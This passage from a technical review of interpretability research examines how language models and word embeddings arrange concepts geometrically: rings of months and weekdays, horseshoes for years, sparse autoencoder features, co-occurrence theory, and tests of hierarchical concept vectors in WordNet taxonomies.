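with the angles in radians. From one end of the line to the other, the first wave completes a little over half a cycle and the second about one full cycle. Because the first wave passes its peak just before each end, the tips of the horseshoe curl inward. The eigenvalues are about 0.07 and 0.02. On a ring, both waves complete exactly one cycle and the eigenvalues are equal.

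Here is how the cut-open week compares with the closed one:

| Measurement | Closed week | Cut-open week |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue ÷ second | 1 | 1.6 |
| Spread of distances from the centre | 0% | 13% |
| Shortest tour follows the calendar | yes | yes |
| Sunday–Monday distance ÷ distance between other neighbours | 1 | 1.6 |
| Largest angle between neighbours, seen from the centre | 51° | 99° |

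The cut-open week passes the tour test because a closed tour always returns to its start, even if the sequence does not. Its spread of 13% is also much closer to a ring's than to a disc's. The clearest way to distinguish it from a ring is to compare the closing step, from the last concept back to the first, with the steps between other neighbours. The closing step is no longer than the others in a ring, but it is 1.6 times as long in the cut-open week and would be six times as long for seven points on a straight line.

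The days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B appear to form a closed ring. Gupta and colleagues report angles of 44.5 to 59.6 degrees between adjacent days, close to the 51.4 degrees of perfectly even spacing, with no gap like the one in the cut-open week. Karkada and colleagues found that, in both word embeddings and a language model, the months formed a loop while the years formed an open curve. The components of that curve rose and fell at different rates, as those of a horseshoe do. GPT-2's "circle" of years is therefore probably an arc. Measuring the distance between 1999 and 1900 would test this directly.

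Unequal eigenvalues are a useful warning of a horseshoe, but nearly equal ones don't rule one out. The horseshoe paper's main data were the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The first three eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The second and third are close, as they would be for a ring, but they come from two separate horseshoes, one for each party. In the paper's model of the data, members of one party spread out along the second component and members of the other along the third, forming a cross when the two are plotted. Many points in a cross lie near the centre, so the distances in the second step of the ring test would distinguish it from a ring.

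### Whole or in pieces

Engels and colleagues had to combine many SAE features to see a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked whether this is typical. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the shape and is active at every point on it. For a circle, the group would have two features.
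- **Shattering:** each feature is active on its own part of the shape, such as one feature per weekday.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features are active on each part, with far more features in total than the shape has dimensions.

They first tested SAEs on artificial data with known answers. They created 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 features that could use between 3 and 25 features at a time.

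The restricted R² score measures how well a few features can rebuild a shape. It adds features one at a time, choosing the direction that explains the most remaining variance, and reconstructs the shape from those features alone. A score near 1 with only two features would mean the SAE had captured a circle. Scores were highest when the SAE could use about four features at a time. With too few, it shared features between unrelated shapes, and with too many, it spread each shape over redundant features.

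To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They analysed only the 16 of 25 listed versions that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. They drew the shapes from nine sets of texts, including a weekday set of 420 prompts of the form "It's {time} on {day}" and others covering ages, temperatures, colours and years.

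None of this produced compact capture. On average across shapes and SAEs, adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number that the shapes' dimensions required. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution. In the weekday plane, different features were most active near different days. Among the features for years, most SAEs had some that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone inspecting one of these features alone would have little reason to suspect a larger shape.

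The shape was more stable across SAEs than the individual features. Bhalla and colleagues found that features from different SAEs matched poorly in direction, though their responses to points on a given shape matched closely. These results are averages over many shapes and SAEs, so they don't show how badly any one SAE breaks up the week, but they suggest that researchers should look for groups of features.

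How to find the right groups is less settled. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best features for each of three shapes (days, colours and temperatures) and compared five measures of similarity between features. Two measures of which features are active together separated the three groups, but the cosine between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. The first of the two is how often a feature is active when another is, and the second is the coupling in an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. The coupling is positive for features that tend to be active together and negative for features that exclude each other, after accounting for the other features and for how often each is active. Negative couplings are informative too, because features for single days would rarely be active at the same time.

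Engels and colleagues suggested that weak clustering might explain why they found so few interpretable shapes. The comparison supports that explanation, but it used only nine features, and clustering by cosine similarity had found the days and months in two models. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by their Ising couplings without specifying any shapes in advance, they recovered temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a previously undescribed shape that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

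## How much of the shape word statistics predict

Word embeddings, which learn only which words appear near each other, arrange the months in a ring, as language models do. A ring of months in a language model might therefore reflect only that "January" appears near "February" in text more often than near "August", rather than any knowledge of how a calendar works. Any claim about the geometry of a language model needs a baseline, which is the shape that counts of word pairs produce by themselves.

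### Counting pairs of words

Karkada and colleagues took their counts from 3.37 million articles of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. In their counts, two words co-occur when they are at most 16 words apart, and closer pairs count for more. Let P_i be the share of the text that consists of word i, and P_ij the share of co-occurring pairs that consist of words i and j. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix records how far each pair departs from that:

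M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

M is 0 for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, and −2, the lowest possible value, for a pair that never co-occurs. For pairs near the chance level, M is almost the same as the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), an older measure called pointwise mutual information. When that ratio is 3, the logarithm is 1.1 and M is 1. But the logarithm is minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur, which makes it harder to work with.

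Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors as it passes through a text, so that words that often co-occur end up with a large inner product. A 2025 paper by Karkada and others showed that the result is close to the solution of a simpler problem, which is to find vectors whose inner products match M as closely as possible. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, the match can be exact, and M is then the Gram matrix of the embeddings. With only d dimensions, the best match keeps the d largest eigenvalues of M and drops the rest. Word i then has the coordinates

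√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i)

where φ₁(i) is word i's entry in the first eigenvector and λ₁ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Simple word embeddings therefore encode the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix. Karkada and colleagues computed their embeddings from M directly, without running word2vec.

When M is computed from Wikipedia, about half of its eigenvalues are negative, but a Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues. Word2vec handles this by training a second set of vectors that represent words as context, and in effect the embeddings keep the size of each eigenvalue but lose its sign. The theory's main predictions ignore this complication. Karkada and colleagues say this is why the predictions typically get the absolute size of the components wrong, although they get the relative sizes and the shapes right.

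### From an interval to a ring

Suppose that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry in M as November and December, or December and January. Each row of M is the row above it shifted by one place, so M is circulant, like the table of similarities for the ideal week earlier. Its eigenvectors are therefore also sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles, k, per year.

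If the largest pair of eigenvalues belongs to k = 1, the first two coordinates of month j are cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12) times a common factor. The twelve months are therefore evenly spaced on a circle, in calendar order.

The assumption about intervals guarantees waves, but the once-a-year wave is the largest only if co-occurrence also falls as the interval grows. In music, a different wave can be the largest. Storan and colleagues counted which chords appear near each other in 371 chorales by Bach, where co-occurrence depends mostly on the musical interval between the chords. The major chords form a ring, but C sits next to G and F instead of next to C sharp and B. This order is called the circle of fifths, and it corresponds to the wave with k = 5.

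Storan and colleagues tested the assumption for the months on a separate 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced the table's 78 distinct entries with seven averages, one for each interval from zero to six months, and these averages explained 87% of the variation. They also compared each month's predicted position with its actual position in the first four components, after rotating each predicted plane to fit. The average cosine was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. The median angle between neighbouring months on the ring was 31 degrees, and even spacing would give 30.

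### Ripples, and how sharp a drop to expect

To predict the sizes of the components, one needs to know how fast co-occurrence falls with the interval. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fits the months well. They place the year on a line from −1 to 1, so that it has length 2, and let a parameter σ set the rate. With σ = 0.5, co-occurrence falls to 37% of its value over every quarter of a year. A mention of January near April could refer to the January before or the one after, so the full formula adds up the contributions from every year. For a large number of evenly spaced dates, the component with k cycles then has the amplitude

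a_k = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²)]

apart from a factor that all the components share. Its eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

The amplitude shrinks as k grows, but never to zero. The components after the ring are waves with two cycles a year, then three, and so on, which researchers call ripples. At σ = 0.5, the first pair of components accounts for 54% of the variance, the second pair 17% and the third 8%. The second pair makes the months look like a saddle in three-dimensional plots. A wave with two cycles a year can be high in January and July and low in April and October, so the ring bends up at two opposite points and down at the two between them. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the dates also traced the predicted curves in the higher components.

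The formula also limits how sharp the drop after the ring can be, a consequence that Karkada and colleagues don't spell out. The second eigenvalue belongs to the wave with one cycle and the third to the wave with two, so their ratio is

(1 + 4π²σ²) / (1 + π²σ²)

This ratio is about 3.1 when σ is 0.5, and it stays below 4 however slowly co-occurrence falls. The limit is lower for smaller sets, about 3.7 for twelve months and 3.2 for seven days. The similarities in the invented week from earlier fall almost in a straight line, so its ratio of 4.5 couldn't come from an exponential. Requiring a tenfold drop before accepting a ring would rule out every ring that exponential co-occurrence can produce.

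Real data can exceed the limit because the exponential doesn't fit the diagonal of the table, which records how often a month appears near itself. Changing every diagonal entry by the same amount adds a constant to all the eigenvalues, which keeps their order but changes their ratios. A ratio somewhat above 4 therefore doesn't rule out an exponential for pairs of different months.

### Years and maps

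Years don't wrap around, so the table for years isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately, again for exponential co-occurrence. The components are still waves, with the same formula for their amplitudes, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For a closed and an open sequence with σ = 0.5, the formulas give:

| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in the first component | 1 | 0.73 |
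| Cycles in the second component | 1 | 1.11 |
| First eigenvalue ÷ second | 1 | 1.7 |
| Second eigenvalue ÷ third | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The open curve is the horseshoe from the previous section. Setting σ to 2 gives the same pair of waves that the statisticians derived for points along a line, so word counts alone predict a horseshoe for years in any model that reflects those counts. The predictions matched the embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years co-occur in an unusual pattern, which breaks the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the interval between years.

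For places on a map, distance replaces the interval. US states aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had no formula for the eigenvectors and computed them numerically from a table in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. The leading components vary slowly across the country, roughly as a gradient from one side to the other. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. This test is looser than the one for months, because they chose the table's two parameters by eye and compared the maps by eye too. They report, however, that the predicted patterns hardly depend on the parameters.

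The same theory explains why a linear probe can read a date or a location from a model. A probe can approximate a straight line by adding up wave components of different frequencies. For many evenly spaced points on a closed sequence, the best probe misses 39% of the variance with one pair of waves, 11% with five pairs and 6% with ten. The error is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the number of components, and Karkada and colleagues confirmed this rate in word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. For locations on a map, the theory's upper limit on the error falls only as 1/√r, so halving the limit takes four times as many components. A probe that reads the year accurately is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate direction for time, since the probe may be combining many waves.

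### How far static vectors get

Researchers can also measure the baseline without any theory by running a published analysis on static word embeddings instead of a language model's activations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) did this for a result by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz used their lists of about 40,000 places and 38,000 people, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors.

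| Vectors | Coordinates (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Word statistics therefore account for a large part of the result, but Llama-2 has a clear lead. Some of that lead comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which keep places or people with similar names separate. On the names that these vectors covered, they scored 0.79 for coordinates, against about 0.9 for Llama-2, and 0.80 for year of death, against 0.82. The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each one is already tied to the right place or person, while Llama-2 has to infer the identity from the name.

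Most of Llama-2's remaining lead on coordinates comes from placing names in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, which is better than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at 0.35, against 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probes on every kind of vector did worse on that continent than a constant guess. A probe can therefore have a high R² and still map places poorly. The comparison still doesn't show that Llama-2 has nothing beyond word associations. Static vectors capture those associations only weakly, because each word has one vector for all its uses, so their scores are a lower bound on what word associations can do.

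### A ring without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring of months depends on how often months co-occur with each other. They set every entry of M for a pair of months to 0, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and the inner products between them were close to the original co-occurrence values that had been removed.

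Their explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". Suppose that every seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

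P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K measures how much the two seasonal patterns overlap. For example, if every word is 50% more frequent than average at its peak and 50% less frequent half a year later, following a cosine, two words with the same peak co-occur 12.5% more often than chance. Words with opposite peaks co-occur 12.5% less often. The rule that only the interval matters, which the theory had to assume for the months, now follows from the seasons.

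This pattern is hard to remove because it is spread over so much of the table. With 1,000 seasonal words evenly spaced through the year, the twelve months contribute only 12 of the 1,000 terms that determine each word's position. Deleting the month pairs therefore shifts each month by only about 1% and changes the seasonal eigenvalues by about 0.01%. December stays in place because it still co-occurs with words like "ski". The embeddings also have only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, which is too few to reproduce the altered table and its zeros exactly. They follow the broad patterns instead.

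To check the explanation, Karkada and colleagues built small tables from the twelve months and a few helper words, still without the month pairs. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. The error kept falling as they added helper words, and fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings followed the cycle of the months, so it isn't surprising that those words restore the cycle. The experiment with the full vocabulary is better evidence because it involved no such selection.

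The ablation suggests that deleting the sentences that mention two months together would not be enough to remove a ring from a language model. But it only edited a table of counts for word embeddings, and nobody retrained a language model on text without the month pairs.

### When there is room for every word

Networks usually represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little to the readings for others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interference can be useful when features tend to occur together. Earlier work treated it as noise that a network should keep small.

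They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists recording which of 10,000 words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. Each word i has a vector w_i with m entries, where m is much smaller than 10,000. The rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

where f_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, b_i is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The sum in the middle is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas", which is usually correct. With m = 1,000, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words pointed towards the months they co-occur with.

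Whether the features form a circle depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a toy version with twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular, so the cycle disappeared. In the Wikipedia version, the ring of months also disappeared as the network got more dimensions, but the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order. Penalizing large weights brought back clusters of related words in a larger network, because sharing directions takes less total weight than giving each word its own.

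The geometry depends on the training objective and the number of dimensions as well as on co-occurrence. Word2vec is trained to make the inner products of word vectors match co-occurrence, so in theory it places the months in a ring however many dimensions it has. An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input, and once it has enough dimensions to represent every word separately, it can do that without using the correlations between words. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions (about 256,000 against 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B), so some compression is unavoidable, but it may affect the months less than rarer words.

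Circles can also form when the training data has no correlations that would produce them. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, with each pair of numbers appearing only once. The network still arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines to calculate. It got 94% of the answers right when the researchers kept only the directions for those values, and 3% when they removed them. For a new shape, they suggest checking whether the layout matches the way its members co-occur. If it does not, the shape probably comes from the task.

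### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs of Karkada and colleagues apply to word embeddings. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows how concepts can emerge as principal components of the training data in a simplified model of next-token prediction. This brings the theory somewhat closer to language models, but the simplified model is still far from a transformer with dozens of layers. The evidence for real language models is that the predicted shapes appear in them, as they do for the months and years in Gemma 2 2B. Nava and Wyart make the same kind of argument for trees. A plausible reason for the match is that transformers learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, as other studies have found.

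The match isn't equally good everywhere. A forum post, *Semantic phonons: lattice vibrations in AI internals*, found a loose arc of months, largely out of order, in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, but a recognisable circle in Gemma 2B. The post attributes the difference to GloVe's small number of dimensions, which is doubtful because Karkada and colleagues found that embeddings with fewer dimensions showed the map of US states more faithfully. Differences in the training text or method could also be responsible. The comparison also favours Gemma, because the post reports the best of its 18 layers, while GloVe has only one set of vectors. A shape missing from one set of word embeddings may therefore be present in another, so a baseline should include more than one set.

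The clearest gap in the theory is that it does not account for context. Word embeddings give each word one position, but a language model can move a word depending on the text before it, as it does when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Tiblias and colleagues also found that the same dates form a circle for one question and clusters for another, which a single table of co-occurrences cannot predict.

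## Testing for a taxonomy

A taxonomy constrains a layout more than a ring does. Birds and fish have to be grouped together as animals, apart from plants, and the same kind of grouping has to hold at every level below. Researchers have explained such layouts in two ways. One explanation starts from what a model should be able to do with a concept and predicts right angles between certain vectors. The other starts from how often words appear near each other and predicts the order of the principal components.

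### A parent plus a refinement

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) first specify how a concept vector should affect a model's output. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely to come next, without changing the relative odds of bird words and mammal words. If it changed those odds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and some particular kind of animal.

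This requirement determines the vector. Adding the animal vector raises a token's score by the inner product of that vector and the token's unembedding. To keep the odds between any two animals the same, every animal word must have the same inner product with the vector, which means that a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. All other words must also share one inner product with it, which Park and colleagues make 0 by their choice of origin. They then set the vector's length so that its inner product with each animal word equals its squared length.

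From these definitions they prove that a child concept is its parent plus a refinement at right angles to it:

ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0

The difference between the bird and animal vectors separates birds from other animals, and it must be orthogonal to the animal vector. For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), bird (2, 1, 0) and fish (2, 0, 1). Subtracting animal from bird and fish then gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Bird and fish have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal part, so the account also predicts that sibling concepts are similar.

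Siblings should also form a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts, a tetrahedron for four, and one dimension higher for each additional sibling. If bird, fish and mammal lay on a single line, no movement along that line could make mammals more likely without changing the odds of birds against fish. The corners don't have to be evenly spaced. *When Language Representations Interact* similarly finds that the Germanic languages form a simplex roughly perpendicular to the vector for the Germanic family, though the distances within it also reflect how alike the languages are.

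The proofs describe what must be true if such vectors exist. They don't show that training produces them, so the rest depends on measurement.

### Estimating 957 concepts

For each WordNet concept, Park and colleagues listed the words for it and for everything below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both mammal and animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The main results are for Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors, which have 2,048 entries each. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

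The estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

u = Σ_w⁻¹ μ_w / ‖Σ_w⁻¹ μ_w‖

ℓ_w = (u · μ_w) u

Here μ_w is the average vector of the concept's words and Σ_w is their covariance matrix. The vector u points in the direction where the words' average is largest relative to their spread, which fits the requirement that all members score alike. The factor u · μ_w sets the length of ℓ_w. Fifty words are too few to determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so the researchers shrink the estimate towards equal spread in all directions. If the spread were equal, ℓ_w would be the average.

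To check that such vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each word's inner product with the vector by the vector's squared length, which should give 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members came out near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, held-out members dropped to about 0. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because a vector fitted to an arbitrary list of words wouldn't give values near 1 for words left out of the fit.

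They also calculated the effect of adding a vector to the final activation. Moving from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the second figure was 1.2, so for a typical pair of one mammal and one reptile, the odds changed by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The requirement therefore holds on average but not for each pair. These shifts also depend only on the unembedding vectors, not on the text, and the researchers computed them for the same words they had used in the estimates. The shifts are therefore a check on the geometry and provide little evidence about how a running model behaves.

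### What unrelated vectors score

To test the hierarchy itself, Park and colleagues measured the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector. This cosine should be 0, and in Gemma it was close to 0 for the true pairs. Almost any two random vectors in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the researchers added a baseline that replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept. Those cosines were far below 0.

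The baseline is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the child c and the supposed parent p are unrelated, so they are perpendicular, and both have length 1. The inner product of c − p with p is 0 − 1 = −1, and c − p has length √2, so the cosine is −1/√2, or −0.71. It is negative because subtracting p puts a negative copy of p into the difference. If the child is twice as long as the parent, the same calculation gives −0.45. Unrelated vectors therefore produce a baseline below 0, and a score of 0 means that the child contains one full copy of its parent.

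Some real hierarchies fail the test. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* applied the same estimator to the activations of two R1-Qwen models on texts about mathematical concepts. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, so a concept's vector was almost unrelated to its parent's. This means that one concept containing another isn't enough to produce the geometry. It doesn't contradict the result for Gemma, which comes from unembedding vectors of single words.

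### What nested word lists produce

A cosine near 0 can also come from the way researchers build the vectors. Suppose a parent has 100 words, 50 of which are also the child's words, and all the word vectors are perpendicular with length 1, so they have no structure. If the parent and child vectors are plain averages of their words, the parent's squared length is 1/100. The inner product of the two averages is also 1/100, because each of the 50 shared words adds 1/50 × 1/100. Child minus parent is therefore exactly perpendicular to parent.

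Park and colleagues derive this in an appendix, and their data show it too, since the cosines stayed near 0 when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. They therefore repeated the test with 70% of each concept's words, drawn separately for parent and child so that the lists no longer nested. The cosines were still near 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The same procedure gives about −0.24 in the toy example, so the shuffled result is close to what unrelated words should produce. The real result must then depend on something that animal words share, whichever of them are sampled.

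Even so, part of this result follows from arithmetic. If the children's lists divide the parent's list between them, the parent's average is the average of the children's, weighted by size. With the same weights, the children's differences from the parent cancel out, and so do the inner products of those differences with the parent. Birds could be more strongly "animal" than the parent only if some other group were less so. For plain averages, then, the cosines can't all be well below 0, whatever the words mean. The measurement also shows that the cosines for individual concepts stay close to 0 instead of scattering widely on both sides, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

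The result also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0. They take this as a reason to whiten, but whitening itself might create the right angles.

### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make that case in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five invented categories of about 100 random words each. One list, printed in the earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots for these categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animals, and so did plots made from random, untrained unembedding vectors.

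Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening, which pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular, and to high dimensionality, which makes even random vectors nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy would pass the test. Their example, which sorts six tokens into "bleggs" and "rubes", contains a slip. They add up the vectors in each category, which gives an inner product of 1 − 3 = −2 for a blegg subcategory with one member, but they report 0. Averaging the vectors instead gives ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, so the argument still holds. It holds only approximately for Gemma 2B, which has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions.

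I think most readers would find the objection to the simplices decisive. Four points always form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and in 2,048 dimensions they practically never do. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* also cites a 2020 finding by Papyan and colleagues that in ordinary classification networks, the categories converge on the corners of a simplex at the final layer. Researchers call this neural collapse, and it happens even when the categories don't form a taxonomy.

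The objection is weaker against the right angles. Park and colleagues don't cite it in the published version of their paper, but two of their controls are relevant to it. The plots show the same words used to compute the vectors, and in 2,048 dimensions some direction will fit almost any hundred words. Held-out words are a harder test, and the shuffled vectors failed it. They also failed the cosine test once the lists were no longer nested. Golechha and colleagues don't apply either control to their nonsense categories.

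They also tested emotions and found that joy words score around 0 on the sadness vector. They had expected negative scores, since joy and sadness are opposites, but Park and colleagues' theory predicts this result because it holds that every word outside a category should score 0 on that category's vector. Such a vector shows whether a word belongs to a category, so someone who wanted to steer a model from sadness to joy would have to use the difference between the joy and sadness vectors.

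### From coarse splits to fine ones

Nava and Wyart start from word counts in Wikipedia, where the normalised co-occurrence of two words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet, to about 29% of its previous value with each additional link. If co-occurrence depends only on that distance, swapping the two branches below any node of a balanced tree leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. Shifting every day by one likewise leaves an ideal week unchanged, and that symmetry produces waves. The tree's symmetry instead produces two kinds of eigenvectors. Some have the same value at every node on a level, and the others have opposite values on the two branches below a single node and 0 everywhere else.

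Take a tree of seven words, with organism at the top, then animal and plant, then bird, fish, tree and flower. Let each word have a similarity of 1 with itself, halving with each link. Bird's similarity is 0.5 with animal, 0.25 with fish and with organism, 0.125 with plant, and 0.0625 with tree and with flower. Now assign +1 to animal, bird and fish, −1 to plant, tree and flower, and 0 to organism. Multiplying bird's row of the table by this list gives

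1 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 1.5

The rows for animal and fish also give 1.5, the plant rows give −1.5, and the row for organism gives 0. The list is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.5. For the split between bird and fish, the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because every other word is equally far from both and cancels. The full set is:

| Eigenvalue | What the component separates |
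|---|---|
| 2.64 | Nothing; all seven values are positive, and larger near the top |
| 1.50 | Animals from plants |
| 0.75 | Bird from fish |
| 0.75 | Tree from flower |
| 0.66 | The top of the tree from the bottom |
| 0.38 | Animal from plant, with the signs reversed one level down |
| 0.32 | The middle level from the levels above and below |

Centring the vectors first would not change the four eigenvalues for splits (1.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.38), because the values in those components already add up to zero. The three eigenvalues for depth would become two, 0.72 and 0.34, and the split between animals and plants would have the largest eigenvalue.

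Nava and Wyart prove that coarse splits come before fine ones in any balanced binary tree if similarity is positive and always falls with distance. In their proof, the table that determines how a small subtree splits is one corner of the table for a larger subtree, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue. The proof extends to trees with more than two branches per node. Most of WordNet is unbalanced, so the theorem holds only approximately there.

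Similarity decays faster in Wikipedia, which makes the order harder to see. If similarity falls to 29% of its value with each link, and each word's similarity to itself is still set to 1, the seven-word tree has eigenvalues of 1.76, 1.38, 0.92, 0.92, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.54. Only 0.04 separates the fine splits from the next depth component, so a little noise would mix them.

### Comparing subspaces

Even without noise, a program may return components that mix the two fine splits, because their eigenvalues are equal. A comparison of one eigenvector at a time would mark these components down, though nothing is wrong with them. Nava and Wyart therefore compare the whole subspaces that the top k eigenvectors span:

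g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀV_k‖²

The columns of U_k are the top k eigenvectors of the model's Gram matrix, and the columns of V_k are the eigenvectors the theory predicts. Each entry of U_kᵀV_k is the cosine between a measured eigenvector and a predicted one. The formula adds up the squares of these cosines and divides by k, so identical subspaces score 1 and a random subspace scores k/n on average for n words. If the two fine splits are mixed at 45 degrees, the four cosines between measured and predicted components are all 0.71 in size, and their squares add up to 2, the same as for a perfect one-to-one match.

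The formula can understate agreement when k separates tied eigenvectors. In the seven-word tree, the top three eigenvectors include only one of the two fine splits. If the third eigenvector is bird against fish in the theory's list and tree against flower in the model's, g(3) is only ⅔, even though the trees agree perfectly.

For the main test, Nava and Wyart sampled balanced binary trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of the 21 root words with enough descendants. As baselines, they shuffled vectors either across the whole vocabulary or, more strictly, only among the 15 words of each tree. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B aligned with the theory much better than both baselines did, as did word embeddings computed from the co-occurrence counts. The result also held without whitening, and with a power law in place of the exponential. With seven-word trees, alignment exceeded the stricter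 baseline for most but not all of the 144 roots with enough descendants.

In activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, alignment was above the baselines but far below that of the unembedding vectors. The researchers used only the word itself as the prompt and didn't search for a better layer, so other prompts or layers might give stronger results. For now, most of the evidence for this geometry comes from the fixed vectors at a model's output.

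Nava and Wyart summarise each tree by adding up g(k) − k/15 over all values of k, for a maximum of 7. A layout could score well on this with little tree structure. If only the first component matched and the rest were random, the expected total would be about 2.0. If the broadest split also matched, but nothing finer did, it would be about 3.2. The curves for individual values of k are more informative than the total. The thousands of trees from one root also reuse the same words, so the variation between them is weak evidence of how well the result would hold for new words.

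The same theory reproduces the results of Park and colleagues' cosine test. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from only the WordNet tree and the fitted decay rate, then applied the estimator to 70% of each concept's words, as before. True parents gave cosines near 0 and random parents gave cosines shifted away from 0, with more scatter than in Gemma.

The seven-word tree shows the same pattern on a small scale. Suppose each concept's vector is the average over its own word and every word below it, and the similarity between words halves with each link. The cosine is then −0.03 for animal and its parent organism, −0.05 for bird and its parent animal, and −0.56 for bird and the wrong parent, plant. Some of this pattern arises because the word lists are nested, as the example is too small to draw separate samples. But it appears even though no language model was involved and nobody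 designed the vectors to support any operation on concepts.

### One map per domain

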